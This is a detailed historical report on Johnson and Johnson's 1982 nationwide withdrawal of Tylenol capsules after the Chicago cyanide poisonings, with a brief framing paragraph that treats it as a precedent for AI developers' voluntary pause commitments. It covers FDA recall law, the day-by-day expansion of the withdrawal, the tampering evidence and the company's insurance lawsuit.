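# The 1982 Tylenol withdrawal as a voluntary corporate halt

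## Tylenol, Johnson and Johnson and drug recalls before September 1982

In October 1982 the American health-care company Johnson and Johnson withdrew Tylenol capsules, part of the country's leading line of painkillers, from sale across the United States. Seven people in and around Chicago had died after taking capsules that someone had laced with cyanide. Moore (1982) reported in *The fight to save Tylenol*, written for Fortune magazine, that the withdrawal covered 31 million bottles with a retail value of over $100 million. No court or federal agency had ordered it, and it has since become the standard example of a firm that stops selling its own product for safety.

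The Tylenol withdrawal raises the general question of when a company will stop selling a profitable product before anyone orders it to. Developers of artificial intelligence now face this question, and some have published pause commitments, which are promises to stop training or releasing models under stated conditions. A developer that kept such a promise would be giving up revenue on its own judgement of a danger, which is roughly what people believe Johnson and Johnson did. Tylenol is an attractive precedent for these developers because the brand returned to the shelves and the company's reputation ended up higher than before. Whether it is a good precedent depends in part on the situation before the poisonings, including what the company stood to lose and what the law could have made it do.

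In this report, a withdrawal means taking a product off sale, whoever decides it, and a recall means getting back units that have already reached shops or buyers. Drug makers produce in numbered batches, or lots, and print the lot number on the package. A lot is the smallest unit they can recall, and a maker that finds one bad lot normally recalls it and leaves the rest on sale. Tampering is deliberate contamination of a product after it has left the maker. A voluntary halt is a company's decision to stop selling or running a product without a binding order from a government or court, though perhaps under pressure. Such an order is called a mandate.

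American drug regulation defines these terms a little differently. Under *Title 21* of the eCFR, the online edition of the federal food and drug rules, a firm's removal of a product is a recall only if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, considers the product illegal and would go to court over it. If the violation is minor, or there is none, the removal is a "market withdrawal". FDA's *Recalls Background and Definitions* gives the example of a product removed because of tampering, with no sign of a fault in manufacture or distribution. The FDA Law Blog traced that position back to at least 2001. The FDA would therefore probably classify the 1982 Tylenol removal today as a market withdrawal. Few people use the terms that way when discussing Tylenol, so this report keeps the plain senses given above.

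### Tylenol's place in the company

Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen, a drug for pain and fever called paracetamol in most of the world. Its maker, McNeil, began selling it in 1955 and became a wholly owned subsidiary of Johnson and Johnson in 1959, according to the federal judge Barry (1986) in *McNeilab, Inc. v. North River Ins. Co*, a lawsuit over who should pay for the withdrawal. From 1960 McNeil promoted the drug to doctors and pharmacists as an alternative for patients whose stomachs could not tolerate aspirin. It started advertising heavily to the public only around 1975.

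Tylenol grew rapidly after that. By 1982, Moore reported, it held 35% of the $1-billion market for pain relievers (Time magazine's figure was 37%), and McNeil's executives expected its share to pass 50% by 1986. Tylenol brought in an estimated 7% of Johnson and Johnson's worldwide sales in 1981 and between 15% and 20% of its profits. On group sales of $5.4 billion a year, 7% is about $380 million. Tylenol therefore earned two to three times as much profit per dollar of sales as the group as a whole.

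Any drug company could make acetaminophen, and competitors did, but McNeil's margin came from brand capital they lacked, the part of a company's value that rests on buyers' trust in a name. James Burke, the chairman of Johnson and Johnson, told Moore that people had first taken Tylenol in hospital or on a doctor's advice, and that the whole business "was based on trust". The value of such trust is hard to weigh in a crisis. Taking the capsules off sale would immediately cost a great deal of money, but leaving them on sale might too, if customers came to associate the name with poison.

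McNeil was one of 150 companies owned by Johnson and Johnson, which believed in letting them run themselves and would have expected McNeil to handle a less extraordinary crisis alone. The parent put its own name on only a few products, such as Band-Aids and baby goods. Company surveys found that, before the deaths, fewer than 1% of consumers had known who owned Tylenol. Burke later thought the group's size had made the choice easier, and said that the decisions would have been "much tougher" had Tylenol been a separate company. That seems right, because Johnson and Johnson earned at least four-fifths of its profit elsewhere and could survive the loss of a brand that might have ruined a firm with no other product.

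The company also had a written statement of its duties, the Credo, which Robert Wood Johnson, then its chairman, wrote in 1943. It puts the doctors, nurses, patients and parents who use the products first, employees and communities next, and shareholders last. Admirers of the withdrawal often credit the Credo for it, but the Credo had applied to every other decision the company made for almost forty years, and it does not specify how much of a product to withdraw.

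### What the FDA could do about a dangerous drug

In 1982 the FDA's main powers over a drug already on sale dated from the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. As *The Expansion of FDA's Enforcement Powers from 1906-2003* (Karuga, 2003) describes, the government could ask a federal court for an injunction against further violations, prosecute violators, and seize adulterated or misbranded goods. The criminal penalties Congress set in 1938 were modest. A first offence without intent to defraud carried up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $1,000, or both. The Act gave the FDA no power to order a company to recall its product.

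*Lack Of Authority Limits Consumer Protection*, a 1972 report by the General Accounting Office, the auditing arm of Congress, shows how seizure worked in practice. A seizure was a civil lawsuit. An FDA district office took samples and tested them, headquarters approved the case, a federal prosecutor filed it, and a marshal went to collect the goods. In the 88 seizures that the auditors could time, the process took an average of 54 days: 22 in the district office, 14 at headquarters, and 18 with the Justice Department and the courts. Shops kept selling the goods in the meantime. Across 91 seizures, marshals got an average of 69% of the goods they had come for, and in 16 of them they got a tenth or less.

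Each seizure also covered only a stated quantity at a stated address. When a food firm found botulism in its canned goods, GAO calculated that clearing the market by seizure would have taken more than 25,000 actions. The firm agreed to recall the cans itself but ran into financial trouble before finishing, and the FDA had to seize the product at 100 locations. Seizures could not have removed 31 million bottles of Tylenol in a week.

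Seizure also probably did not apply to most of the Tylenol. It covered products that broke the law, and nearly all the Tylenol in the country was exactly what its label claimed. A poisoned bottle in Chicago was plainly adulterated, but an untouched bottle in a Denver drugstore was dangerous only in that nobody could be sure it was safe. A prosecutor would have had some trouble basing a complaint on that uncertainty.

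So the agency relied on asking firms to recall their products. In fiscal year 1971 it monitored over 1,900 recalls, all legally voluntary. GAO auditors examined 142 and found that 106 had begun at the FDA's request. Firms took an average of 15 days to act on those requests. In nearly a quarter of these cases they took more than 25 days, and buyers took home an average of 38% of the product during the delay. In April 1971 the FDA told one maker of digitalis, a heart drug, that its pills were too strong. The company asked for time to run its own tests and agreed to a recall 111 days later, after a personal appeal from a senior official. About 84,000 pills, 42% of those distributed, were never recovered. GAO concluded that the law should provide a new power to order recalls, and raised the matter with Congress and the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, whose department included the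 FDA.

Six years later the FDA, still without that power, published guidance on how to conduct voluntary recalls. *Recalls (Including Product Corrections)* (1978), a part of the Code of Federal Regulations that has since been amended in places, describes recall as "a voluntary action" that firms take because they have a responsibility to protect the public. A firm may begin one at any time. The FDA may request one in urgent cases, when a product on the market presents a risk, the firm has not begun a recall, and the agency judges that it must act to protect public health. The agency grades the hazard, reviews the firm's plan, and can warn the public through the press. If the firm refuses, or carries out the recall badly, the FDA may turn to seizure or other court action. The guidance also advises companies to prepare by writing a recall plan, keeping good distribution records and using enough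 lot coding to identify the bad batches.

A drug company in 1982 was therefore under no mandate to recall a product, but its choice was not free, because the FDA could back a recall request with a slow, clumsy lawsuit or a quick, simple public warning. The warning was surely more frightening for a brand that depended on trust.

### What has changed by 2026

Congress has since given the FDA the power to order recalls of many other products. *Modernizing the Recall Process for a Healthier America*, written in 2023 by Mettler, an FDA official, lists foods, medical devices, certain biologics (medical products from living sources, such as vaccines), tobacco and cosmetics, but not ordinary medicines.

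Controlled substances are the exception. The Congressional Research Service's *The SUPPORT for Patients and Communities Act (P.L. 115-271)* (2018) describes a law on the opioid epidemic that the president signed in October 2018. Under the resulting section of the U.S. Code, *Notification, nondistribution, and recall of controlled substances*, the government can order everyone from manufacturer to pharmacy to stop distributing a controlled substance immediately if it finds a reasonable probability of death or serious harm. The FDA can now act this way against Tylenol with codeine, a controlled substance, but still not against Tylenol without codeine, the kind involved in the 1982 deaths.

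Attempts to give the FDA authority to order drug recalls have repeatedly failed. Industry lobbyists blocked one in 2012, according to *US FDA Would Get Mandatory Recall Authority For Drugs*, a report in the trade publication Pink Sheet on a later attempt that a House committee approved in 2020. The FDA had found elevated levels of belladonna, a plant poison, in Hyland's homeopathic teething tablets. It approached the manufacturer about a recall in January 2017, but the manufacturer had still not agreed to one by mid-February, according to Brennan (2017) in *House Bill Seeks to Add Mandatory Drug Recall Authority to FDA's Arsenal*. The agency confirmed to Brennan that it could not compel a drug recall.

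President Biden's budgets for 2024 and 2025 asked Congress to extend the recall power to all drugs. President Trump's budgets for 2026 and 2027 did not, according to a comparison in the law firm Faegre Drinker's *FDA-Related Legislative and Regulatory Proposals and Funding Change the President's FY27 Budget* (2026). A March 2026 bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Protecting Americans from Unsafe Drugs Act of 2026* (2026), would make that change mainly by replacing "controlled substance" with "drug" in the 2018 provision. The bill went to committee the day it was introduced and had gone no further by June.

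The FDA almost never orders recalls, even where it has the power to. Congress gave it that power over medical devices in 1990, and GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) counts four uses, the last in 1992. Manufacturers carried out all 3,934 device recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024 voluntarily. The manufacturer had found the fault in 3,788 cases and the FDA in 145; one recall followed a formal FDA request. These figures do not show whether companies acted of their own accord or to avoid being ordered to.

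Drug recalls are still described in the language of 1978. In FDA's interview *Understanding Drug Recalls with Dr. Ileana Elder*, the head of the agency's drug-recall branch describes a recall as a voluntary action by a company. The word also appears in announcements of routine recalls. In July 2026 an Indian manufacturer recalled four lots of an allergy tablet because they contained traces of another drug, and the headline of the announcement, FDA's *Unique Pharmaceutical Laboratories* (2026), includes the word "voluntary".

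Nearly every drug recall in 1982 was legally voluntary, including those that firms dragged out for months, and recalls of most drugs still are. We can therefore learn almost nothing about Johnson and Johnson from the fact that it acted without an order. We could learn more by comparing the Tylenol withdrawal with the ordinary recalls of the time, which covered particular lots and usually followed a request from the FDA, starting about two weeks after it.

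### The decision not to insure

Johnson and Johnson had considered recalls before 1982, at least in its insurance department. Judge Barry repeats findings that Judge Lacey made in a related case and that the company did not dispute. Frederick Molineux, the company's director of corporate insurance and risk manager, had identified a product recall as a risk that could be financially catastrophic. He also knew that a member of the public might tamper with a packaged product after the company had sold and delivered it. In 1979 he told the executive committee that insurers would cover losses from a recall or withdrawal, but at a prohibitive price.

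The company had once carried recall insurance from Aetna but had let it lapse. Its annual insurance reports to the board stated that it had none. Department policy was to insure a risk only as a last resort, and Lacey found that Molineux had consciously decided to leave recall costs uninsured. In August 1982, a month before the deaths, the company's broker offered it a form of cover known as product integrity or impairment insurance.

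This seems to conflict with a story Burke told Moore. At the executive committee's planning meeting, just after Labor Day in 1982, Burke had asked what would happen if something happened to a brand as profitable as Tylenol. "Nobody could come up with anything," he recalled. Both accounts can be true, because the court's finding about tampering concerns what Molineux knew, while the warning that reached the committee three years earlier was about the price of recall insurance in general. But someone at the company had already thought of a possible threat. Because the company had chosen to carry the recall risk itself, it would have to pay for any withdrawal, whether of one lot or of every capsule in the country.

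## From one lot to every capsule: 30 September to 5 October 1982

Mary Kellerman, a twelve-year-old in a Chicago suburb, died on the morning of Wednesday 29 September 1982 after taking Extra-Strength Tylenol. Adam Janus, a postal worker, died the same day at home in Arlington Heights, another suburb. His brother Stanley and sister-in-law Theresa collapsed in the same house while planning his funeral, according to the ABA Journal, the American Bar Association's magazine. Mary Reiner, who had given birth about a week earlier, and Mary McFarland also died after taking poisoned capsules elsewhere in the suburbs.

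Helen Jensen, the village nurse in Arlington Heights, told CBS News that nobody had any idea what was killing three members of the Janus family. She went to the family's house with the police that night and found a bottle of Tylenol, with a receipt showing that they had just bought it. Six capsules were missing and three people had taken them, so she concluded that the Tylenol was to blame. Some people at the hospital doubted her at first, according to WTTW, a Chicago television station.

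By chance, paramedics had kept the Kellermans' bottle. Late that night an investigator found that both bottles came from the same lot, MC2880, and noticed a smell of almonds, a sign of cyanide, as The Caucus Blog (2019) recounts. Laboratory tests confirmed the poison. Of the 44 capsules left in the Janus bottle, four contained cyanide, at nearly three times the fatal amount, and the other 40 were harmless. Someone could therefore take capsules from a poisoned bottle for days without falling ill, so a half-used bottle was not necessarily safe.

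### Thursday 30 September: one lot

At ten on Thursday morning, the county medical examiner told a press conference that contaminated Tylenol had caused the deaths and urged people not to take the capsules. Meanwhile, police in Arlington Heights were removing bottles from the village's shops.

Johnson and Johnson learned of the deaths from a reporter. Moore reported that Jim Ritter of the Chicago Sun-Times phoned at about ten to ask for background on Tylenol, without knowing why his editor wanted it. He soon phoned back to say the medical examiner had linked three deaths to the capsules. Burke put David Collins in charge of the response and sent him by helicopter to McNeil's plant in Fort Washington, Pennsylvania. Collins had been McNeil's chairman for only a month. He knew so little about the deaths that he asked an old college roommate, a Chicago lawyer, to go to the medical examiner's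 office and find out what he could. Managers at the plant covered the walls of the president's office with sheets of paper listing victims, lot numbers, shops and shipping routes.

McNeil withdrew lot MC2880 nationwide that day. Arthur Hull Hayes, the FDA's commissioner, described the sequence of events to a House subcommittee on 15 October, in testimony preserved in an Alaska State Legislature (1983) file on an anti-tampering bill. By Thursday night five people were dead and the FDA suspected no other lot, according to *Tylenol users, take care* (1982), an editorial in the University Daily Kansan, a student newspaper. A drug maker would normally have withdrawn one lot on that evidence, but McNeil did so within hours rather than the typical two weeks or so.

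The FDA's advice to the public already went further than the withdrawal. Hayes testified that a press release of 30 September told consumers not to use any Extra-Strength Tylenol capsules until the circumstances of the deaths were clearer. Time's *Poison Madness in the Midwest* called the agency's warning belated and dated it to Friday, 1 October, when the FDA also held a press conference. Hayes listed the releases by date, so his date for the first is probably right, though that release may have attracted little notice.

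The company also made an embarrassing mistake on Thursday. Collins's first question at the plant was whether anyone used cyanide there, and McNeil's executives said no. Later that day he learned that a quality-control laboratory next to the factory used it to test the purity of raw materials. The press office announced the correction on Friday morning. Moore thought the company's openness made up for the damage. The timing probably helped too. On Thursday, news of cyanide next door to the production line would have made it easy to imagine an accident or a murderous employee, but by Friday morning the company had good evidence that the plant was not the source.

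### Friday 1 October: two lots and one city

That evidence reached Collins at about three in the morning, when a phone call woke him in a motel near the plant. The sixth victim's capsules had come from a different lot, made at McNeil's other factory in Round Rock, Texas. It was very unlikely that anyone had poisoned capsules at both factories. Collins missed the significance at first. He told Moore that all the news meant to him was "now I've got two lots to recall instead of one".

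McNeil withdrew the second lot nationwide on Friday. In greater Chicago it withdrew every Extra-Strength capsule, whatever its lot. Companies usually withdraw products by lot, which works for manufacturing faults because the lot number identifies the bottles likely to share the fault. The poisoned bottles had different lot numbers but had been bought in the same area, so McNeil based the wider withdrawal on location.

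Hayes described two nationwide lot withdrawals, but Time listed three recalled lots: MC2880, 1910 MD and 1801 MA. Elsewhere in his testimony, Hayes mentioned 1801 MA as a third lot involved in the poisonings, so the company may have added it to the recall over the weekend. The company also sent half a million warnings to doctors, hospitals and distributors.

Many shops had not waited for the company. The Midwestern chains Jewel and Walgreen took all their Tylenol off sale. Time reported that by Friday it was virtually impossible to buy Extra-Strength Tylenol in the Chicago area or in many other parts of the country. The company's decision about Chicago therefore made less difference to what people there could buy than its wording suggests. By the end of the day the death toll had reached seven, including Paula Prince, a flight attendant who died in her Chicago apartment.

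### The weekend: a city ban and 1.5 million capsules

Over the weekend the city of Chicago went further than the company. Petros, then a section chief in the city's health laboratories, recalls in *People, politics and poison* that Mayor Jane Byrne announced the removal of all Tylenol products from the city's shops. An Associated Press story in the Oregon Daily Emerald, *Another bottle of tainted Tylenol found in Chicago suburban store* (1982), dates the order to Saturday 2 October. An FDA packaging rule, published on 5 November and kept in the same Alaska file as Hayes's testimony, describes a ban on both sale and use.

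The city's order was a local mandate. The company had already withdrawn Extra-Strength capsules from the city, so the order added Regular-Strength capsules and tablets. Johnson and Johnson itself never withdrew the tablets. Histories that describe the whole withdrawal as voluntary tend to omit the city's order.

The city's laboratories spent the weekend testing bottles that police and health department messengers brought in. Staff worked 12-hour shifts, Petros writes, pulling capsules apart by hand and searching the white powder for crystals of potassium cyanide. They could not rely on the smell of almonds, which only about half of people can detect. By Monday they had to scale back the testing because that day's routine samples were due to arrive.

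The FDA was testing on a much larger scale, with more than 1,100 field staff collecting and analysing capsules and following up reports of illness. Hayes testified that in four days they tested over 1.5 million capsules from nearly every state. They found one poisoned bottle that had not killed anyone, on a shelf in the Chicago area. No capsule from outside the area contained cyanide. On Sunday, ABC radio was already reporting negative results from California, Arizona, New Mexico, Oklahoma and Texas, according to Past Daily's *October 3, 1982*, which also notes that television advertisements for Extra-Strength Tylenol had stopped nationwide. By early November the FDA and other agencies had tested 1.7 million capsules, still without finding cyanide outside Chicago.

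The tests could not show that the rest of the country's Tylenol was safe. If the average bottle held 50 capsules, as the Janus family's did, the 1.7 million capsules tested would have filled about 34,000 bottles, roughly one in 900 of the 31 million the company eventually withdrew. When a random sample contains no bad items, a common rule of thumb puts the highest plausible rate of bad items, with 95% confidence, at three divided by the sample size. For 34,000 bottles, that is about one in 11,000, which would allow for some 2,700 poisoned bottles among 31 million. The true limit was higher because the FDA's sample was not random and many of its bottles came from Chicago.

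The absence of deaths elsewhere was more reassuring. Five bottles had killed seven people in three days, and thousands of such bottles would almost certainly have been noticed. By early November the FDA had investigated about 270 deaths and illnesses possibly connected to Tylenol, and had confirmed no cyanide poisoning from the capsules beyond the Chicago cases. It did not count the death reported in the University Daily Kansan's *Tylenol Linked to Death in Philadelphia* as a confirmed case, although that article and some other press reports suggested there had been poisonings outside Chicago.

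Clearing the shelves in Chicago removed poisoned capsules from sale. On 21 October, authorities still checking the bottles the city had ordered off sale found one from a Dominick's supermarket with more than 13 contaminated capsules, according to the Oregon Daily Emerald. It was the second unsold poisoned bottle found. A few days later, investigators confirmed an eighth poisoned bottle overall, which a customer had bought in suburban Wheaton, the University Daily Kansan reported in *Poison-tainted Tylenol bottle purchased in Chicago suburb* (1982).

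### Monday 4 and Tuesday 5 October: every capsule

By Monday Burke had begun to argue for taking Extra-Strength capsules off sale everywhere. He went to Washington to meet FBI and FDA officials. Both agencies, he told Moore, advised him not to be hasty. That evening the nationwide withdrawal still covered only the suspect lots.

Late on Monday the FDA received a report from Oroville, in northern California, where a man had fallen ill after taking Extra-Strength Tylenol. He recovered. Tests on capsules from his bottle revealed strychnine, a different poison from the one in Chicago. On Tuesday McNeil told retailers nationwide to withdraw all Extra-Strength and Regular-Strength capsules. It also halted production, according to *News stories from Tuesday October 5, 1982*, which summarises that day's coverage in the New York Times.

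The Oroville poisoner appeared to be a copycat. New Zealand's health department tested capsules that people there had handed in, including some from the same batch as the Californian ones, and found neither cyanide nor strychnine, according to *Poison panic grips U.S.A* (1982), a report in the New Zealand newspaper *Press*. This is consistent with someone adding the strychnine in the Oroville area.

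A copycat made a nationwide withdrawal more reasonable. Until Monday night the evidence had pointed to poisoning in one metropolitan area, and taking the capsules off sale there seemed to contain it. After Oroville, the danger was that anyone who had followed the news could poison capsules in any shop. The FDA's November rule describes a plastic bottle with a snap-on top and a wad of cotton in its neck, inside an unsealed carton. This packaging complied with the regulations of the time, but a person could open it, swap the capsules and put it back without leaving an obvious trace. Regular-Strength capsules could be poisoned just as easily, which would explain why the company withdrew them too, although every contaminated capsule so far had been Extra-Strength.

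Tablets stayed on sale outside Chicago. Capsules made up 35% to 40% of the Tylenol line, so even at its widest the withdrawal left most of the line on the market. The company offered to exchange customers' capsules for tablets and bought bottles back from shops. It was therefore carrying out a recall as well as a withdrawal, while trying to keep its customers.

### What the FBI and the FDA advised

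Burke's account of his Monday meetings supports a popular story that Johnson and Johnson was more cautious than the government. He told Moore that the FBI did not want a recall because it would show the poisoner that he could bring a major corporation to its knees. He said the FDA had argued that a recall "might cause more public anxiety than it would relieve". After Oroville, the FDA agreed that Burke had to recall all the capsules.

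Hayes did not mention the meeting, or any such advice, in his testimony eleven days later. He described a series of public warnings, which were broader than the company's withdrawals until Tuesday:

| Date | FDA's advice to consumers | What the company withdrew |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 30 September | Do not use Extra-Strength capsules | Lot MC2880, nationwide |
| Friday 1 October | The same, repeated at a press conference | A second lot, nationwide; all Extra-Strength capsules in greater Chicago |
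| Monday 4 October | Continue to avoid nonprescription Tylenol capsules | Nothing further |
| Tuesday 5 October | Avoid Extra-Strength and Regular-Strength capsules nationwide | All Extra-Strength and Regular-Strength capsules, nationwide |

For most of those six days, the government was telling Americans not to take capsules that the company still let shops outside Chicago sell.

The two accounts can both be true. The FDA might have wanted people to avoid the capsules for a few days while it tested them, and still have thought it too soon for a nationwide recall. But the reason Burke attributed to the agency is puzzling. Hayes and his colleagues had told people on national television and radio not to take the capsules, and it is hard to see how a recall would have alarmed the public much more. The FBI's reason is easier to believe, because it concerned the effect on the criminal.

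Burke was present, and Moore published Burke's account within two months, so it is fairly good evidence that someone at each agency urged him to wait. It is weaker evidence of how strongly they urged it, or whether they were stating an official position, because Moore's article includes no comment from either agency. Burke also had a brand to rebuild, and the story made the company look good. Hayes was defending his agency's performance before Congress and had no reason to volunteer that it had recommended delay, so his silence about the private advice proves very little. His testimony is good evidence for the warnings, which were public and easy to check.

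Johnson & Johnson's *Letter to the Honorable Richard S. Schweiker* (1982), written to the health secretary on 3 November, praises the FDA's professionalism and mentions no disagreement. This does not settle the matter either, because the company was then working with the agency on new packaging rules and was unlikely to raise a disagreement in a letter of thanks.

Even if Burke's account is fully accurate, the company did not defy the government. He proposed a nationwide recall on Monday but held off after hearing objections. He went ahead on Tuesday, after a new poisoning, with the FDA's agreement.

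### Where the tampering happened

McNeil's executives had decided by Thursday night that the poison had not come from their plant. They reasoned that if someone had put too little cyanide into a mixing machine to be detected, the drug would have diluted it until it was nearly harmless, and the capsules would have gone all over the country. The company had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the FDA reached it too after inspecting Fort Washington on 30 September and Round Rock the next day.

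Hayes gave the subcommittee several reasons to think the capsules were poisoned after manufacture. They came from three lots, which the two plants had made in January, March and April 1982. If the poison had entered during manufacture, it would have had to enter at two distant plants in three different months, and then kill people in only one metropolitan area within the same three days. The amount of cyanide also varied from capsule to capsule, which suggests that someone filled them by hand.

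FDA chemists found that a gelatin shell begins to deteriorate six or seven days after cyanide first touches it. Capsules from the victims' bottles and from a drugstore in suburban Schaumburg were just starting to deteriorate, so the cyanide had probably been in them for about a week, and certainly not since the spring.

Another of his reasons was weaker. One victim's bottle contained both Regular-Strength and Extra-Strength capsules, and only the Extra-Strength ones held cyanide. The plants made the two kinds in separate areas, so the mixing must have happened later. But the victim could have combined two bottles at home, in which case the mixture is not evidence of what the poisoner did.

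This evidence makes it very unlikely that the capsules were poisoned at the factories, but it doesn't rule out tampering between the factories and the shops. The official view is that someone took or bought bottles from shops, put cyanide in some of the capsules and returned the bottles to the shelves. The dissenting claim is that the tampering happened in the distribution chain, for instance in a warehouse that supplied the shops. If so, the poisoner probably had access to stock through work, and the security of the companies handling Tylenol would come into question.

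Some of the FDA's evidence is compatible with the dissenting claim. The decay of the gelatin shows roughly when someone added the cyanide but not where, and a worker in a Chicago warehouse in late September would have left the same traces as a shopper. Two of the lots were shipped to the Chicago area in mid-August, and bottles of the third were available there at about the same time, so all three could have been together in a warehouse as easily as in a shop. Hayes said only that the tampering had happened after the capsules were shipped to distribution points and "most likely" after they reached the shelves.

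By November the FDA was more confident. Its packaging rule stated that the pattern of contamination was inconsistent with poisoning at intermediate points in the distribution chain, mainly because the deaths had occurred in one place over a short time. This is a strong argument against a warehouse that supplied several states, but a weaker one against a local warehouse. A better objection to a local warehouse is that the bottles came from shops owned by several companies, including Walgreens, Dominick's and a small grocer in Winfield. A worker at one chain's warehouse could not have reached them all, although a worker at a shared wholesaler might have. The small number of contaminated bottles also suggests someone going from shop to shop, because a poisoner with access to a warehouse full of Tylenol could have contaminated many more.

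Tampering in the shops remains the better explanation. But the same FDA document reports no conclusive evidence of the exact circumstances, and the case against tampering at a local warehouse is much weaker than the case against tampering at the factories.

### An unsolved case

Investigators struggled from the start to work out what kind of person they were looking for. Tyrone Fahner, the Illinois attorney general, was coordinating the investigation. On 3 October he suggested that more than one person was involved, because some of the poisoned capsules showed signs of tampering and others did not (*Investigators suspect conspiracy in Tylenol cyanide poisonings*, University Daily Kansan, 1982). According to Past Daily, he also said that investigators were considering disgruntled former employees and people who had complained in shops. By late October a team of more than 100 had made little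 progress.

Moore reported that midway through the week of the nationwide withdrawal, McNeil received a letter that threatened more poisonings and demanded $1 million, payable to a numbered account at a Chicago bank. The letter seems to have arrived too late to influence the decision to withdraw the capsules. Its writer, James Lewis, became the best-known suspect and spent more than 12 years in prison for extortion. After his arrest he gave investigators a detailed account of how the killer might have worked, and many of them long believed that he was responsible. He always denied it, and his DNA did not match samples from the bottles. He died in 2023, and nobody has ever been charged with the murders.

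On 23 September 2026, authorities in Idaho announced that they had identified a man who poisoned himself with cyanide in a Boise church in 1982 as Dr. Mathew Francis Betkouski, according to Newsday's *Idaho case may be connected to the 1982 Tylenol murders, officials say* (2026), an Associated Press report. Tim Cooper, the county detective who reopened the case in 2019, said his team had come to see Betkouski as a possible suspect in the Tylenol murders. Betkouski had worked in drugstores. Acquaintances described him as volatile and fascinated by the idea of a perfect crime, and said he had once spoken of cyanide as a way to kill undetected.

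The evidence connecting him to Chicago is weak. He never lived in Illinois. Photographs show he visited the Chicago area a year before the murders, but investigators do not know whether he returned in 1982. The cyanide in his desk appeared to be homemade and was a different compound from the one in the capsules. FOX 13 News Utah's *Man investigated for possible ties to Tylenol murders identified after 44 years* (2026) reported that investigators had not established a clear link. Chicago police said they were in contact with police in Idaho and that the case remained open, but did not say whether they considered Betkouski a suspect.

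## How voluntary the withdrawal was

The withdrawal of 5 October was voluntary, since no federal order required it. When the company made the decision, though, Tylenol had already lost much of its market.

### Pressure before 5 October

The FDA's warnings were advice to consumers and put no legal duty on McNeil. In his testimony, held in the Alaska State Legislature file, Hayes mentioned no recall order or formal request for one. Still, the warnings made it hard for McNeil to defend keeping Tylenol on the market.

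Shops had more direct power because they could stop selling Tylenol at any time, and many did so before McNeil asked them to. A photograph in Moore's article shows a clerk taking bottles off the shelves of a New York pharmacy on Thursday 30 September, when McNeil had withdrawn only one lot. Some pharmacies removed every Tylenol product and others only the Extra-Strength capsules, according to Drug Topics' *Amid tampering crisis magazine urges caution*. Shopkeepers had little reason to wait, since they could sell customers another painkiller, and a poisoning would have brought press coverage and perhaps lawsuits.

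By the first weekend, before it announced a national recall, McNeil had also agreed to pay for collecting unused and unsold Tylenol, which Time said could cost millions of dollars. Time did not say how large an area the promise covered.

Chicago's order went further than advice, but its date is slightly uncertain. The Associated Press dated it to Saturday 2 October. According to the catalogue entry for Jarvinen's press photograph *Mayor Byrne, Police Superintendent Brzecek, and Dr. Hugo Muriel address the Tylenol tampering and murders* (1982), the mayor announced emergency steps at City Hall on Friday. Galvan wrote in *The Chicago Tylenol Murders* (2022) that the city had all Tylenol products pulled from grocers and pharmacies within 48 hours. Perhaps Byrne announced the measures on Friday and the order to shops followed on Saturday. If so, the company withdrew Extra-Strength capsules from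 greater Chicago on the day of her announcement and may have expected the order.

Neither Galvan nor Petros names the law that Byrne relied on. The best evidence that the order was binding is Behof's (1982) November report in the Chicago Sun-Times that the ban on selling any Tylenol product was still in force. Collins hoped to discuss lifting it with the mayor. The company had never wanted to stop selling tablets, yet about six weeks later it still needed the city's permission to sell them in Chicago. The city had about 3 million people, a little over 1% of the country's population, so the order covered only a small part of the market.

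No state appears to have banned Tylenol before 5 October. Hayes told Congress about state and local proposals to require safer packaging but mentioned no state ban on sales. States could act quickly, however. After another poisoning near New York in 1986, New York and nine other states banned the sale of Extra-Strength capsules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Agencies Pursue Massive Probe of Tylenol Poisoning*, and New York City sent police to check shops. If Johnson and Johnson had kept selling capsules after the Oroville poisoning, it might well have faced similar bans in 1982.

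Customers were leaving too. Moore reported that sales of Tylenol products initially fell by 80%. The withdrawal accounts for only part of that fall, because capsules made up only 35% to 40% of the line. Even if capsule sales fell to nothing, sales of the other products must have fallen by about two thirds. Most of those products were still legally on sale, and nobody had found poison in them. Some of the fall came from Chicago's ban and from shops that had removed all Tylenol products, and the nationwide withdrawal of capsules may have frightened people off tablets. But tablet sales still give a rough idea of how capsules would have sold had they stayed on sale, though capsules would surely have done worse.

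Customers had not yet settled on a replacement. Sales of other nonprescription painkillers rose by 10% in the week after the deaths, according to the Associated Press story *Tylenol scare causes run on other products* (Oregon Daily Emerald, 1982). Tylenol had accounted for a third of nonprescription painkiller sales, so its competitors had gained only about a fifth of its former business, partly because they had run short of stock and many shoppers could not find an aspirin-free product. The shortage would not last, since the maker of Anacin-3, another acetaminophen brand, put its factories on round-the-clock shifts. The longer Tylenol stayed under suspicion, the more of its customers would switch to another product.

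### What the company could still choose

Withdrawing the capsules nationwide was the largest choice the company made freely. Outside Chicago, no order stopped McNeil from supplying them to any shop that would take them. Burke reported that the FBI and the FDA had advised caution, and that advice would have given him a respectable excuse for waiting.

The company also made the decision to include Regular-Strength capsules, though it had less freedom in this than the usual accounts suggest. The FDA's press release of Monday 4 October, as Hayes described it, advised against "nonprescription Tylenol capsules", which taken literally covers both strengths. McNeil may have been matching its withdrawal to the agency's advice.

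McNeil had no obligation to pay for bottles that customers had already taken home. It could have told people to throw the capsules away, at almost no cost to itself. Its offer to exchange them for tablets probably got more bottles out of homes than that advice would have. Moore reported that most of the $100 million recall cost came from buying bottles back from retailers and consumers and shipping them for disposal.

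According to Barry, the company also withdrew Tylenol capsules and certain other McNeil products in seven foreign countries between 30 September and 7 October. Foreign governments may have had some influence on this, since the FDA had sent a telex about the poisonings to 54 national drug regulators on 1 October, and the company's foreign affiliates were in touch with their health ministries.

The company took five days to expand the recall from one lot to every Tylenol capsule in the country, which was fast for the time but slower than the FDA's warnings.

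### The lawsuit against the insurers

The fullest evidence about the company's motives comes from its attempt to recover the cost of the recall. On 11 November 1982, Burke said that the company would absorb the cost rather than raise the price of Tylenol, and that its lawyers were checking whether any of its insurance policies would pay. McNeil sued its insurers before the end of the year. Estimates of the recall-related costs ranged from $40 million to $150 million before settling at about $100 million.

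McNeil had no recall insurance, so it sought payment from its business interruption insurer and from eight companies that had sold Johnson and Johnson excess liability cover, which pays damages above the limit of a firm's basic policy. The business interruption claim failed in 1985. Barry decided the liability claim the following year.

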